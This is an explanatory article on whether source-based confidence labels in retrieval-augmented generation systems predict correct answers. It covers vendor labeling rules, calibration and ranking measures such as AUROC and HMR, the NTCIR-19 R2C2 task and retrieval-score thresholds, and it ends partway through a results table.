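# Do provenance-based confidence labels in retrieval systems track answer correctness?

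## What provenance-based confidence labels are

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages that seem relevant to a question from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer, usually with citations that a reader can follow. Companies use RAG for customer service, internal search and legal research. Part of its appeal is the hope that a model will fabricate less when it has documents to draw on. Some legal research services have even guaranteed citations free of "hallucination" (fabricated content), but Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) noted that they had offered no hard evidence for this.

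Many RAG systems print a label beside the answer: High, Medium or Low, or sometimes a percentage. Often this is a provenance label, which the system computes from how closely the sources match the question, how much of it they cover and how directly the answer cites them. It differs from model confidence, which comes from the language model's own token probabilities, repeated samples or stated certainty. It also differs from an estimated probability that the answer is correct, which someone would have to fit to a record of right and wrong answers. A provenance label might still separate right answers from wrong ones, but finding out requires knowing what goes into it and at which point in the process.

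### From a question to a cited answer

*Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues, 2026) describes a search assistant for the National Bank of Egypt's website. Before it takes any questions, the system cleans the bank's web pages and cuts them into passages of up to 280 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This produces 962 passages from 555 documents, in Arabic and English. The system indexes each passage twice, once for keyword search and once as a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.

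When a question comes in, each index returns up to 50 candidates. The system merges the two lists by rank, with a formula known as reciprocal rank fusion:

$$RRF(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{vector}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)}$$

Here $r$ is the position of passage $d$ in each list. A passage ranked first in both lists scores 2/61, about 0.033, however well it matches the question. A reranker, a model that processes the question and a passage together, then rescores up to 20 of the remaining passages and keeps five. If this evidence passes a gate, the system gives a language model up to 2,000 tokens of text with up to three sources to cite, and the model writes the answer. Finally, the system checks whether the passages support the answer's claims. If they do not, the model tries once more, and after a second failure the system declines to answer.

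A system can assign a confidence label after the search, after judging whether the passages suffice, or after the model has written and cited its answer. A label assigned before the model writes cannot depend on what it writes, so a "High" label would stay the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

The bank's confidence score is of this early kind. Its core is a weighted sum of six signals: the score of the leading passage (weight 0.25), the agreement between the passages' category and the question's (0.20), the certainty about the user's intent (0.15), the mean of the top five scores (0.15), the agreement among scores (0.15) and the diversity of sources (0.10). If the system is confident about the intent but the passages' metadata contradict it, the system multiplies the core by 0.55. The final score is three quarters core and one quarter keyword relevance, and below 0.42 the system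 gives no answer. For example, a core of 0.6 and a keyword relevance of 0.5 give a score of 0.575, which is above the threshold. With the contradiction, the score falls to about 0.37, which is below it. Rayyan and colleagues state that the result is "not a calibrated probability of answer correctness".

### The signals

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage matches the question. It is the easiest signal to obtain, because the search already produces it. Some designers also use it to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The tax assistant in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), for example, treats a similarity above roughly 0.55 as a coarse indication that it is. But designers tune these scores for relevance, and *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a relevant passage may not contain enough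 information to answer the question. A page about replacing a lost bank card closely matches the question "What does it cost to replace a lost card?" even if it never mentions a fee.

Coverage is meant to catch that case. It is how much of the information needed for the answer the retrieved passages contain. The system in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* estimates it by asking a language model, for each document, whether the document contains enough to answer the question, and reading off the probability the model gives to "yes". Simpler systems count matching documents. The word also has a slippery second use. The score in *CLIMB* (2026), a system that answers questions about images, combines coverage with consistency and specificity, and there coverage means that the selected passages back the claims in the answer. An answer that ignores half of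 the question can do perfectly well on that test. (*CLIMB* uses the score to decide whether a revised answer beats the previous one and when to stop revising, and its designers, too, decline to read it as a probability.)

The remaining signals concern citations. Citation directness is whether the cited passage states the answer or only gives background from which a reader could infer it. Citation support is whether the passage backs the claim it is attached to. Google Cloud sells a check for citation support, which *Check grounding with RAG* describes as a score from 0 to 1 that roughly approximates the share of an answer's claims that the supplied facts back. Google's models used to return a list of similar scores, one for each citation, but the list is empty from Gemini 2.5 onward, according to Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*.

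*BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version. The system has to quote a span from a passage for every claim it records. A program outside the model checks that the span occurs in the passage, and two other models check that the span entails the claim. The system then derives confidence from the distinct passages that carry a verified claim, so the answering model cannot rate itself.

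None of this establishes citation faithfulness, which is whether the cited passage produced the answer. A model can answer from memory and attach a fitting source afterwards. Sakai, Tao and colleagues draw this distinction between faithfulness and groundedness in *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*.

Designers often mix the families. An experimental tool for journal editors, described in *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History* (2026), looks in a submitted paper for evidence on a reviewer's comment and computes

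$$\text{Confidence} = 0.15R + 0.25M + 0.45E + 0.15S$$

where $R$ is retrieval strength, $M$ is how strongly a model judges that the evidence supports the comment, $E$ is how specific the evidence is and $S$ is how widely it is spread over the paper, each between 0 and 1. The weights have consequences. Hold $R$ at 0.6 and $S$ at 0.5. Fully specific evidence that only half supports the comment ($E=1$, $M=0.5$) scores 0.74, while evidence that fully supports it in vaguer terms ($E=0.3$, $M=1$) scores 0.55. For pointing an editor to passages worth reading, which is the tool's purpose, that may be a sensible order. As a ranking of which comments are right it would be odd, and the tool's designers call the score "not a universal measure of truth".

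### Four products and their labels

A system needs either numeric cut-offs or a rule stated in words to turn such signals into High, Medium and Low labels. Commercial vendors mostly publish rules stated in words.

Mobile Locker sells a content platform to pharmaceutical companies, and its AI assistant answers questions from the presentations a customer has uploaded. Its help article *Understanding AI Assistant Responses* defines the assistant's confidence labels. High requires several documents with detailed information that closely matches the question. Medium requires one detailed source or brief mentions in several. Low means the search found only minimal or loosely related material. Each source is also tagged Direct if it answers the question, Supporting if it gives background, or Tangential if it mentions the topic in passing. Mobile Locker says the rating reflects how well the documents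 matched the question, and warns that a Low answer "is not necessarily wrong". The article has no similar warning about High, although elsewhere Mobile Locker tells users to verify critical information. As written, the rule would count two presentations that repeat the same outdated slide as two documents.

Mobile Locker may not follow its rule exactly. In a sample response from September 2025 that it publishes for developers, the answer to "What is Mobile Locker?" is labeled high with a single presentation as its source. The help article suggests the label should be Medium, though the sample could be older than the rule. The company does not document whether the search software or the language model assigns the label. If the model does, the label partly reflects the model's confidence, even though it is described in terms of sources.

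Inventive AI drafts replies to requests for proposals, the long questionnaires that corporate buyers send to vendors. Its *What is a Confidence Score?* explains that every answer starts at High and loses points for missing citations, a low share of sentences with references, a poor match between the text and its source, personal data, a risky tone or noncommittal phrases such as "it depends". A false statement is unlikely to trigger these checks if it uses firm language, has a citation on every sentence and stays close to the source's wording, but an answer that rightly says "it depends" loses points. Inventive AI acknowledges in *How does AI RFP software show where each answer came from?* that "showing a source is not the same as being right", and it calls the scores "advisory heuristics".

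Paxton AI, a legal research tool, added its Confidence Indicator in July 2024. The company contrasted it with scores that language models generate about themselves, and named contextual relevance, the evidence provided and the complexity of the query among its criteria, according to LawNext's *Paxton AI Releases Benchmarking Data Showing 94% Accuracy* (2024). The examples in Paxton AI's *Confidence Indicator* all concern one custody dispute. A vague request for help with "family law" in Pennsylvania and New York City gets a Low label. The label rises to Medium when the user adds the parents' divorce and living arrangements, and to High when the user also asks what courts in each state consider in determining custody. The question changes from one example to the next (as does the user's choice of courts to search, in LawNext's account). The examples don't include a check of any answer against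 the law, though a clearer question may well produce a better answer. Even so, the company describes High responses as "the highest quality and reliability" in text quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024). It says users may choose to rely on Medium responses for less critical tasks, but should validate every answer.

The gap between what a label measures and what its maker says about it is widest at Amazon Kendra, a search service for companies' internal documents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Amazon Kendra launches confidence scores* (2020) offered customers "the estimated accuracy of a search result" in four categories, from Very High to Low. AWS's *ScoreAttributes*, the documentation for programmers, defines the same field as "a relative ranking for how relevant the response is to the query". Such a ranking puts results in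 order of relevance, but it doesn't tell a customer how often results with a given label are right, as an estimate of accuracy would. According to AWS's *scoreAttributes*, Kendra assigns Low only to results of the type "document", so a short answer that it extracts from a text cannot carry that label.

Kendra's passage search attaches one of these categories to every passage it returns, according to AWS's *kendra / Client / retrieve*. For RAG, AWS suggests sending the passages to a language model together with the question. Kendra therefore assigns a label such as Very High to a passage before any answer exists. AWS closed Kendra to new customers on July 30, 2026, as announced in its *Amazon Kendra API Reference*, but the same labels appear in its assistant Amazon Q Business, where they express the "confidence level of the relevance score".

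The legal assistant Law Cyborg shows an "estimated certainty score" as a percentage. The company explains in *Source Citations & Confidence Notes* that higher scores indicate a close, direct match between the question and the sources, so this score is also a provenance label. Unlike words such as High, which leave the scale open, it is formatted as a probability.

None of the four makers appears to publish how often its High answers are right and how often its Low ones are. They publish overall accuracy, if anything. Paxton AI reports 93.82% on 1,600 questions from a Stanford benchmark of legal hallucinations, ranging from 89.86% to 100% across eight kinds of task. That average leaves out the 11.4% of questions on which the tool abstained; it answered 83.3% of all the questions correctly. The breakdown does not show how many of the wrong answers were labeled High. Paxton said it would release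 the detailed data, which might allow someone to work that out if the data include the labels. Inventive AI's *Maximize Every RFP, Maximize Your Revenue* advertises both "over 95%" and "over 90%" accuracy in the same FAQ answer, and the company acknowledges elsewhere that its figures are its own and that no independent test supports them.

### Four events a label might predict

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the annual fee on a certain card. The assistant can succeed in at least four ways. First, its search finds a relevant passage, such as the card's product page. Second, the retrieved text is sufficient context, meaning that it contains enough for a plausible, definite answer, true or not. Here, the page meets that condition by stating a fee. Third, the citation supports the claim because the cited page gives the same fee as the answer. Fourth, the answer is correct because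 the bank currently charges that fee. If nobody has updated the product page since last year's fee increase, an answer that repeats the page's fee meets the first three conditions but is wrong.

Rayyan and colleagues tested the bank assistant on 26 cases, and the events did not always occur together. The search found the expected source in all 17 cases for which they had named one, and the answer cited that source in 15. The system wrote 22 answers, and an automated judge found 16 fully supported by the retrieved text. Of the 26 cases, 18 met the strict standard for success, which required the expected behavior, a supported answer and the right citation. The sample was small, the judge was the same language model that had written the answers, and the 22 answerable questions had helped to shape the system's rules. Nobody checked by hand whether the answers were correct, so the results do not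 cover the fourth event.

In a larger test of the search alone, the system judged 214 of 220 questions answerable. A confidence score that passes 97% of questions can do little to distinguish among them. For the 210 questions with a known target page, the search returned that page in its top five results only 171 times. Even if all six refusals were for questions where the search had missed the page, at least 33 questions passed the gate without it. Another page may have held the answer in some of those cases.

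An answer can also be wrong when every check on its sources has succeeded. Knafou and colleagues tested their system on questions about films. Asked which food Hannibal Lecter is associated with, it answered "fava beans" with a confidence of 100. The reference answer was "Liver with Chianti", and the system's own verified quotations contained the full line, with the liver, the beans and the wine. On questions that asked for a count, every item the system recorded was true, but the items didn't show that the list was complete. Separate runs reached different totals because each counted only the items it had recorded.

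Conversely, a model may answer correctly from its training even when the search returned nothing useful. The four events therefore don't form a sequence in which each guarantees the one before it, and a label that predicts one well may predict another badly.

### Calibration, ranking and selective accuracy

There is more than one way to judge how well a label predicts correctness. Suppose a system gives 300 answers, 100 under each label, and 90 of the High answers are right, 60 of the Medium and 30 of the Low.

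A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right. The imaginary system states no probabilities, so we cannot yet call it calibrated or miscalibrated. It would be perfectly calibrated if it printed 90%, 60% and 30% in place of the words, but badly overconfident if it printed 99%, 95% and 90%. Sakai and colleagues call a system overconfident when it gives a wrong answer a high score and underconfident when it gives a right answer a low one. They object that the usual measures of calibration do not distinguish between the two.

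AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC) is the probability that a signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The imaginary system's AUROC is 0.78. Knafou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.463, slightly below chance, for the confidence score in their simplest configuration, where 12 of the 13 answers with a confidence below 50 were right. With only six wrong answers among 64 questions, this estimate is far too imprecise to show that the score ranked answers backwards, but it also gives no evidence that the ranking was useful. Knafou and colleagues' explanation is that the score counts passages that passed the check, so it reflects how much the system had read more than how well the evidence supported the answer.

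Selective accuracy is accuracy on the answers a system keeps when it withholds those with the lowest confidence. The imaginary system is right 60% of the time overall, 75% if it withholds the Low answers and 90% if it shows only the High ones. Withholding answers based on a poor signal can lower accuracy. In one test in *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), a study of retrieval scores as confidence signals, a RAG system answered 65.8% of all queries correctly, but only 39.1% of the queries whose top similarity scores were in the highest 10%.

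AUROC and selective accuracy depend only on how the labels rank the answers. Both would stay the same if the imaginary system printed 99%, 95% and 90%, or "gold", "silver" and "bronze". A label can therefore rank answers well without stating a probability. A system that printed 60% beside all 300 answers would be calibrated but would not rank them, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

Knowing that High answers are right more often than Medium ones, and Medium more often than Low, is of limited use to a reader judging a single answer. That order may hold in two document collections even if High answers are right nine times in ten in one and six times in ten in the other, harder one. To find the rates for a particular collection, someone has to check a set of its answers and count how many are right under each label.

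## What such a label can and cannot say about correctness

A label's formula does not show how often its High answers are correct, although we can work out what that rate depends on. Designers also have good reasons to base labels on sources.

### The case for provenance labels

The documents a search retrieves affect the answer. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), one language model answered the same questions using the top two documents from each of three search methods. Its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was 0.33 with the weakest method and 0.48 with the strongest. A label that tracked the quality of the retrieved text could therefore help predict whether an answer is correct.

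A reader can also check such a label. If Mobile Locker's assistant tags a presentation as Direct, the user can open it and see whether it answers the question. There is no similar way to check a language model's statement that it is 90% sure. (Whether readers take the trouble is another matter.)

A label computed from sources need not depend on how confident the model sounds. In one experimental run, Knafou and colleagues let the answering model set its own confidence on their film questions. It got 60 of 64 right, but its average confidence in the four wrong answers was 82.5%. Asking the model several times and treating agreement as confidence can also mislead. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the example of a RAG system asked which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument in Egypt. The system retrieved material on Ramesses II, whose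 temple is next to that one, and gave his name all five times. The right answer is Seti I. Only a comparison with the retrieved passages, which contradicted the answer, flagged the error. In Julka's tests, all five samples agreed on 42% of the wrong answers from a system that searched a knowledge graph, and on 59% of those from ordinary vector search. Checks on the evidence and the retrieval flagged most of these errors.

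Finally, a Low label can point to a remedy. If the passages don't cover the question, the system can search again, or the user can look for the missing document. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses its confidence estimate to decide whether to stop or retrieve more. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) argues that a system able to explain why an answer is uncertain may be more useful than one that always gives a single fluent answer. Combining everything into one score loses much of this benefit. Julka keeps the checks on the answer, the evidence and the retrieval separate, so that a warning shows which part to distrust. A rule that required answers to pass all three checks accepted only 7.7% of them, but 91.9% of those were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers. On datasets not used to set the rule, 81.6% of the accepted answers were correct.

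### From sufficient context to a correct answer

Most provenance labels are at best a judgment about whether the retrieved text is sufficient context. *SURE-RAG* (2026), a method for making that judgment, treats it as a separate question from whether an answer contains a hallucination. When *SURE-RAG* and a judge based on GPT-4o were compared on both tasks, the one that ranked higher at judging sufficiency ranked lower at detecting hallucinations.

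The step from sufficiency to correctness follows from the rules of probability:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{correct} \mid \text{label}) ={} & P(\text{correct} \mid \text{sufficient}) \times P(\text{sufficient} \mid \text{label}) \\
& + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{insufficient}) \times P(\text{insufficient} \mid \text{label})
\end{aligned}
$$

This formula assumes that the label gives no further information about correctness once we know whether the context is sufficient. That is a reasonable starting point for a label based only on sources, but it may not hold. For example, if close matches tend to go with easy questions, answers labeled High would be correct more often than the formula predicts.

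Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and has sufficient context for 600 of them. Its label, simplified here to High or Low, is right about sufficiency 90% of the time. Answers are correct 85% of the time with sufficient context and 45% of the time without it, since the model can sometimes answer from memory. Experiments have measured these two accuracies for real systems, but invented values are enough to show the mechanism.

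| Label | Sufficient | Insufficient | Right answers | Right answers once the documents are out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 540 | 40 | 477 of 580 (82%) | 315 of 580 (54%) |
| Low | 60 | 360 | 213 of 420 (51%) | 195 of 420 (46%) |

When the documents are current, the label is clearly useful, with an AUROC of about 0.68. But a third of the errors (103 of 310) are in answers labeled High, and half of the answers labeled Low are right. Even if the label were always correct about whether the context was sufficient, AUROC would rise only to 0.72, because the system would still get some answers wrong with sufficient context and some right without it.

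The gap between High and Low is the product of two differences:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& P(\text{correct} \mid \text{High}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{Low}) \\
& \quad = [P(\text{correct} \mid \text{sufficient}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{insufficient})] \\
& \quad\quad \times [P(\text{sufficient} \mid \text{High}) - P(\text{sufficient} \mid \text{Low})]
\end{aligned}
$$

In the example this is 0.40 × 0.79, or about 32 percentage points. A better label increases only the second factor. The first depends on the model, the questions and whether the documents are true.

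If the documents go out of date and accuracy with sufficient context falls from 85% to 55%, every label stays the same, because an outdated page matches the question as closely as before and covers as much of it. High answers are then right 54% of the time and Low answers 46%. AUROC drops to about 0.54, barely better than guessing, and more than half of all errors are labeled High. If accuracy with sufficient context fell below 45%, High answers would be right less often than Low ones, even though the labels would still reflect sufficiency as accurately as before.

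### Labels fixed before the answer

A label that the system computes before the model writes has a further limit. Julka describes the answers to a question $q$ as draws from

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(r \mid q, c)\, p(c \mid q)$$

where $c$ is a set of retrieved passages and $r$ an answer. The search settles on some $c$, and the model then produces an answer from it, with some randomness. A label computed at that point is a function of $q$ and $c$ alone, so it is the same for a right and a wrong answer drawn from the same passages.

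Suppose a model answers one question ten times from the same passages and is right seven times. The label cannot identify the three wrong answers, though it could distinguish this question from a harder one. A label of this kind can therefore estimate how likely a given system is to answer a question incorrectly, but it cannot detect an error in a particular answer.

Even without randomness, a different model may do better or worse with the same text. Knafou and colleagues' best official run had five wrong answers. On three of those questions, another team gave the right answer using only passages that they had supplied. Those three errors arose when the answers were written, and a label based on the passages alone would have been the same for both teams.

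The remedy is to assess the answer as well as its provenance. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) compared ways of predicting how much retrieval improves an answer, and the best predictors used the generated text. The generated text probably helps predict correctness for the same reason, although correctness is a different target.

### Several sources with one origin

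Many labels rise with the number of sources that agree. This is sound if the sources are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and any one source gives the right answer 80% of the time. If three sources looked into the matter separately and agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 0.98$$

If two of them copied the third, the chance is still 80%.

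In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. All had passed an automatic check of the final answer, but in 33.2% the assistant cited several web addresses that led back to a single origin. The number of citations therefore overstated the support for these answers, although the copying had not made them wrong. It would overstate the support for a wrong answer in the same way.

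Such copies are common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles, mostly because newspapers print the same agency story or share an owner. The true share is higher, since many of the matching articles were not in the sample.

A label based on the number of documents, like Mobile Locker's, goes up with each copy. Copies may also sway a language model that judges the evidence. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of them after one news report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance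 rate. The note did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 76% of the claims after three copies without it and none with it.

A designer could remove duplicates before computing the label. Metales and colleagues' text-similarity detector recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second test, which checked for new names in the later article, caught most of the rewrites, but only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that shared a source with an earlier one.

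Sources can also partly overlap. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems* (Sakai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion of whether an answer supported by claims A and B together deserves more confidence if claims A, C and D together also support it. The group left this open. The second set of claims can still support the answer if B is false, but neither set can if A is false, so together they cannot make the answer more certain than A.

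### Cutting a score into three levels

Most products in the previous section show a word, though the system probably has a numeric score. Replacing the score with a word need not lower AUROC much. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and answers that score 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The AUROC of this ideal score is 0.83. If the designer cuts it into three equal bands, AUROC falls only to 0.80.

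The High label covers answers whose chance of being right ranges from 67% to 100%, with an average of 83%. A reader who could see the numbers could keep only the top tenth of answers and be right 95% of the time. A reader who sees only the labels can do no better than 83%, by keeping only the High answers. The label also changes when the chance of being right rises from 66% to 67%, but stays the same when it rises from 67% to 99%.

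Badly placed cuts do much more damage, even though the underlying score is still perfect. With cuts at 0.05 and 0.10, nine in ten answers are labeled High, only 55% of those are right, and AUROC drops to 0.59.

### How to test a label

With only three levels, a few hundred graded answers are enough for a first test. The tester should sample randomly within each level, because a sample from all answers might contain hardly any Low ones. Graders mark each answer right or wrong, preferably without seeing its label. They need to check sources outside the system's own documents, or they will mark answers from outdated pages as right.

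The result for each level is a proportion $\hat{p}$ of $n$ answers, and it needs an interval. A common choice, which Metales and colleagues also use, is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If 85 of 100 High answers are right, the interval runs from roughly 77% to 91%. With 17 right of 20 it would run from 64% to 95%, and with 340 of 400 from 81% to 88%.

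Showing that one confidence level is more accurate than another can take more than 100 answers per level. If 85 of 100 High answers and 75 of 100 Medium answers are correct, the difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 21. Because that interval includes zero, the test would not yet have shown that High answers are correct more often than Medium ones.

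The test answers must also be new to the people who designed the label. Knafou and colleagues wrote rules that considerably improved their confidence scores, but they had already studied the 64 questions they used to test those rules. They note that the rules still need to be tested on unseen questions.

The test result can also go out of date. In the invented example, a tester who graded High answers while the documents were current would have reported about 82%, and that figure would be badly wrong once the documents were outdated. It makes sense to repeat the test whenever the collection changes, and also when it has gone unchanged for a while, because laws and prices may have changed in the meantime. One group in Sakai and colleagues' workshop report proposed judging systems in fields such as law and medicine on whether their information is valid at the time of the question.

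### HMR and the R2C2 task

If a system prints numbers, a tester can also score them directly. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. To score overconfidence and underconfidence separately, Tetsuya Sakai of Waseda University proposed the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR) in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2024). With $p(i)$ as the confidence in answer $i$, between 0 and 1, $I^-$ as the set of wrong answers and $I^+$ as the set of right ones,

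$$R_O = 1 - \frac{1}{|I^-|}\sum_{i \in I^-} p(i), \qquad R_U = 1 - \frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i \in I^+} \bigl(1 - p(i)\bigr)$$

$$HMR = \frac{2 R_O R_U}{R_O + R_U}$$

$R_O$ is one minus the average confidence in wrong answers, and $R_U$ is the average confidence in right ones. Each is set to 1 if there are no answers to average. Their harmonic mean, HMR, is 0 if both are 0 and stays low unless both are reasonably high, so high confidence in right answers can't make up for constant overconfidence.

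In Sakai's example, a system answers nine questions. Its confidence in the seven right answers is 0.4 twice, 0.6 twice and 0.8 three times, which gives an $R_U$ of 0.629. Its confidence in the two wrong answers is 0.4 and 0.6, so $R_O$ is 0.5 and HMR is 0.557. If its confidence in the first wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6, HMR falls to 0.489, as it should, but ECE improves from 0.178 to 0.156. This happens because the 0.4 and 0.6 answers share a bin in which the system was underconfident on average, so extra confidence in a wrong answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

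Sakai proves that HMR never rewards a change of this sort, and shows that ECE and three other measures sometimes do. One of the three is the Brier score, but his counterexample uses a version that needs a probability for every candidate answer. With one confidence per answer, a tester can average the squared distance between each confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. This version of the Brier score also penalizes both kinds of error every time.

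A less obvious weakness of HMR is that a system can raise it by exaggerating its confidence, so a good HMR is no evidence of calibration. Suppose the invented system with current documents printed the true rates, 82% on High answers and 51% on Low ones. Its HMR would be 0.51. If it printed 100% and 0% instead, its HMR would rise to 0.68, although about half of the answers marked 0% would be right. Its simple Brier score, where lower is better, would worsen from 0.19 to 0.32.

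The measure is at the center of R2C2 (RAG Responses: Confident and Correct?), a shared task at NTCIR-19, the current round of a Japan-based evaluation series. According to Sakai and colleagues, the organizers collected about 550,000 documents from Wikipedia and a Star Wars encyclopedia and wrote questions about films. Some teams submit ranked passages, and others may use anyone's passages to produce an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and up to ten supporting claims. One language model discards claims that the cited passage does not entail. Another marks the answer correct or incorrect, assuming the remaining claims are true, and people correct the results where necessary.

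*RAG Responses* (Tao, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample submission for a question asking which actor appeared in a film called *The Manchurian Candidate* and later played Captain America. The answer, Anthony Mackie, is correct and has a confidence of 90. Of its five supporting claims, two are relevant, two are true to their passages but irrelevant, and one is false because it combines the names Laurence Harvey and Janet Leigh into an actor called "Harvey Janet". Only the answer's correctness and its confidence count toward HMR. The task does not specify how a system should compute its confidence, so provenance scores and the model's own estimates can be compared on the same questions.

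The organizers' overview is due in the proceedings of the December 2026 NTCIR conference, but Knafou and colleagues already report some results. Teams submitted 25 sets of answers, scored on 64 questions. Knafou and colleagues' best official entry, which based its confidence on a count of verified passages, answered 92% of the questions correctly and ranked sixth on accuracy. But it ranked 13th on HMR, with 0.49, because its confidence in its five wrong answers averaged 65%. Six of the 12 entries above it on HMR answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly.

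Knafou and colleagues point out that a system can get an HMR of 0.5 by reporting a confidence of 50 every time, and a perfect 1.0 by getting every question wrong with a confidence of 0. They propose multiplying HMR by accuracy, which fixes the second problem but doesn't stop exaggerated confidence values from raising the score. One of their later rules assigned a confidence of 100 if the model's longest stretch of reasoning was shorter than the median, and 0 otherwise. This raised the HMR of their simplest configuration from 0.27 to 0.66, even though, by their figures, 26 of the 31 answers given a confidence of 0 were right.

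## Experiments on retrieval scores

A retrieval score could predict whether the search found a relevant passage and whether the answer is right, but much of the experimental work tests only the first.

### The case for a similarity threshold

Many developers treat the retrieval score as a measure of confidence and set a cut-off. The system then either withholds passages that score below the cut-off from the language model or declines to answer. *The Magnitude Mirage* names LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, as examples.

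*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* tests a tax assistant that declines to answer if the best passage's similarity to the question falls below a fixed threshold. The assistant searches 10,491 passages from 298 public documents of the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York. On 55 test questions, the best passage scored above 0.55 for most of the questions that the documents could answer. Lower scores came mainly from questions that were ambiguous, lay outside the collection or required combining rules from several jurisdictions. Even a coarse warning may be worth having, because a wrong answer about tax can do more harm than no answer.

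Reviewers judged whether the cited text supported the claims (94.5%), whether claims appeared without evidence (1.8%) and whether the assistant was right to decline (88%), but not whether the answers were correct. They worked from the cited excerpts, which may be out of date. The paper doesn't compare similarity with any of these judgments. Its evidence for 0.55 is an observation about which questions the documents cover.

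The number is also specific to one embedding model, the component that turns texts into vectors. The tax assistant uses version 1.5 of a model from the BGE family. Hugging Face's *bge base en* warns that scores from an earlier version fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 does not show that two sentences are similar. Version 1.5 reduces the problem, but the page still advises relying on the order of the scores and not on their absolute values. Other models also give unrelated texts high scores. In Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user of an E5 model reports a similarity of 0.79 between "armadillo" and "read". With that model, a threshold of 0.55 would probably let everything through. Texts can also score very high despite differing in meaning. Jina AI, which makes embedding models, measured 0.93 between "Berlin is the capital of Germany"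 and the same words in a nonsensical order.

The advice to rely on the order of scores works for ranking candidate passages for one question, but a threshold or a High label compares scores across questions.

### Two lists with the same top score

Researchers in information retrieval have worked for more than twenty years on query performance prediction, which means estimating whether a search succeeded without asking anyone to judge the results. Many of their methods use the whole list of scores. Suppose two questions produce these scores for their first five passages:

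| Question | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Top score | Gap from 1st to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

Two questions can have the same top score even if they differ in how clearly the best passage stands out. For question A, one passage fits much better than the others. Question B might be about the fee for replacing a bank card, in a collection where dozens of pages discuss bank cards. The search returns pages on the right topic, but none stands out as the one with the fee.

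A simple model shows what the gap adds. Write the score of passage $i$ for question $q$ as

$$s_i = b_q + m_i$$

where $b_q$ is a baseline that the question gets with almost any passage in the collection, because of its wording or topic, and $m_i$ is what this passage adds. The top score includes the baseline, so a question can score high just because its baseline is high. In the gap the baseline cancels out:

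$$s_1 - s_k = m_1 - m_k$$

Real scores are messier than this, and the gap can also be misleading. If the collection holds many copies of the right page, the gap may be small even though the search succeeded.

### The top score and the gap in 28 datasets

*The Magnitude Mirage* compares the top score with the gap (the first score minus the 25th) and four other measures of how the scores spread, using 11 retrievers (search models) and 28 datasets. Four of the datasets contain questions that a search can largely handle by matching meaning. Questions in 12 others require reasoning about time, and those in the remaining 12 require logic or several steps of inference. A search counts as successful if at least one relevant document is among the first 25 results.

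The table below shows the average AUROC across retrievers, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last row comes from a separate test with a different target, answer correctness.

| Target | Top score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document found, matching by meaning | 0.69 (0.58–0.75) | 0.75 (0.63–0.81) |
| Relevant document found, reasoning about time | 0.58 (0.47–0.65) | 0.66 (0.53–0.71) |
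| Relevant document found, logical reasoning | 0.55 (0.52–0.61) | 0.62 (0.61–0.65) |
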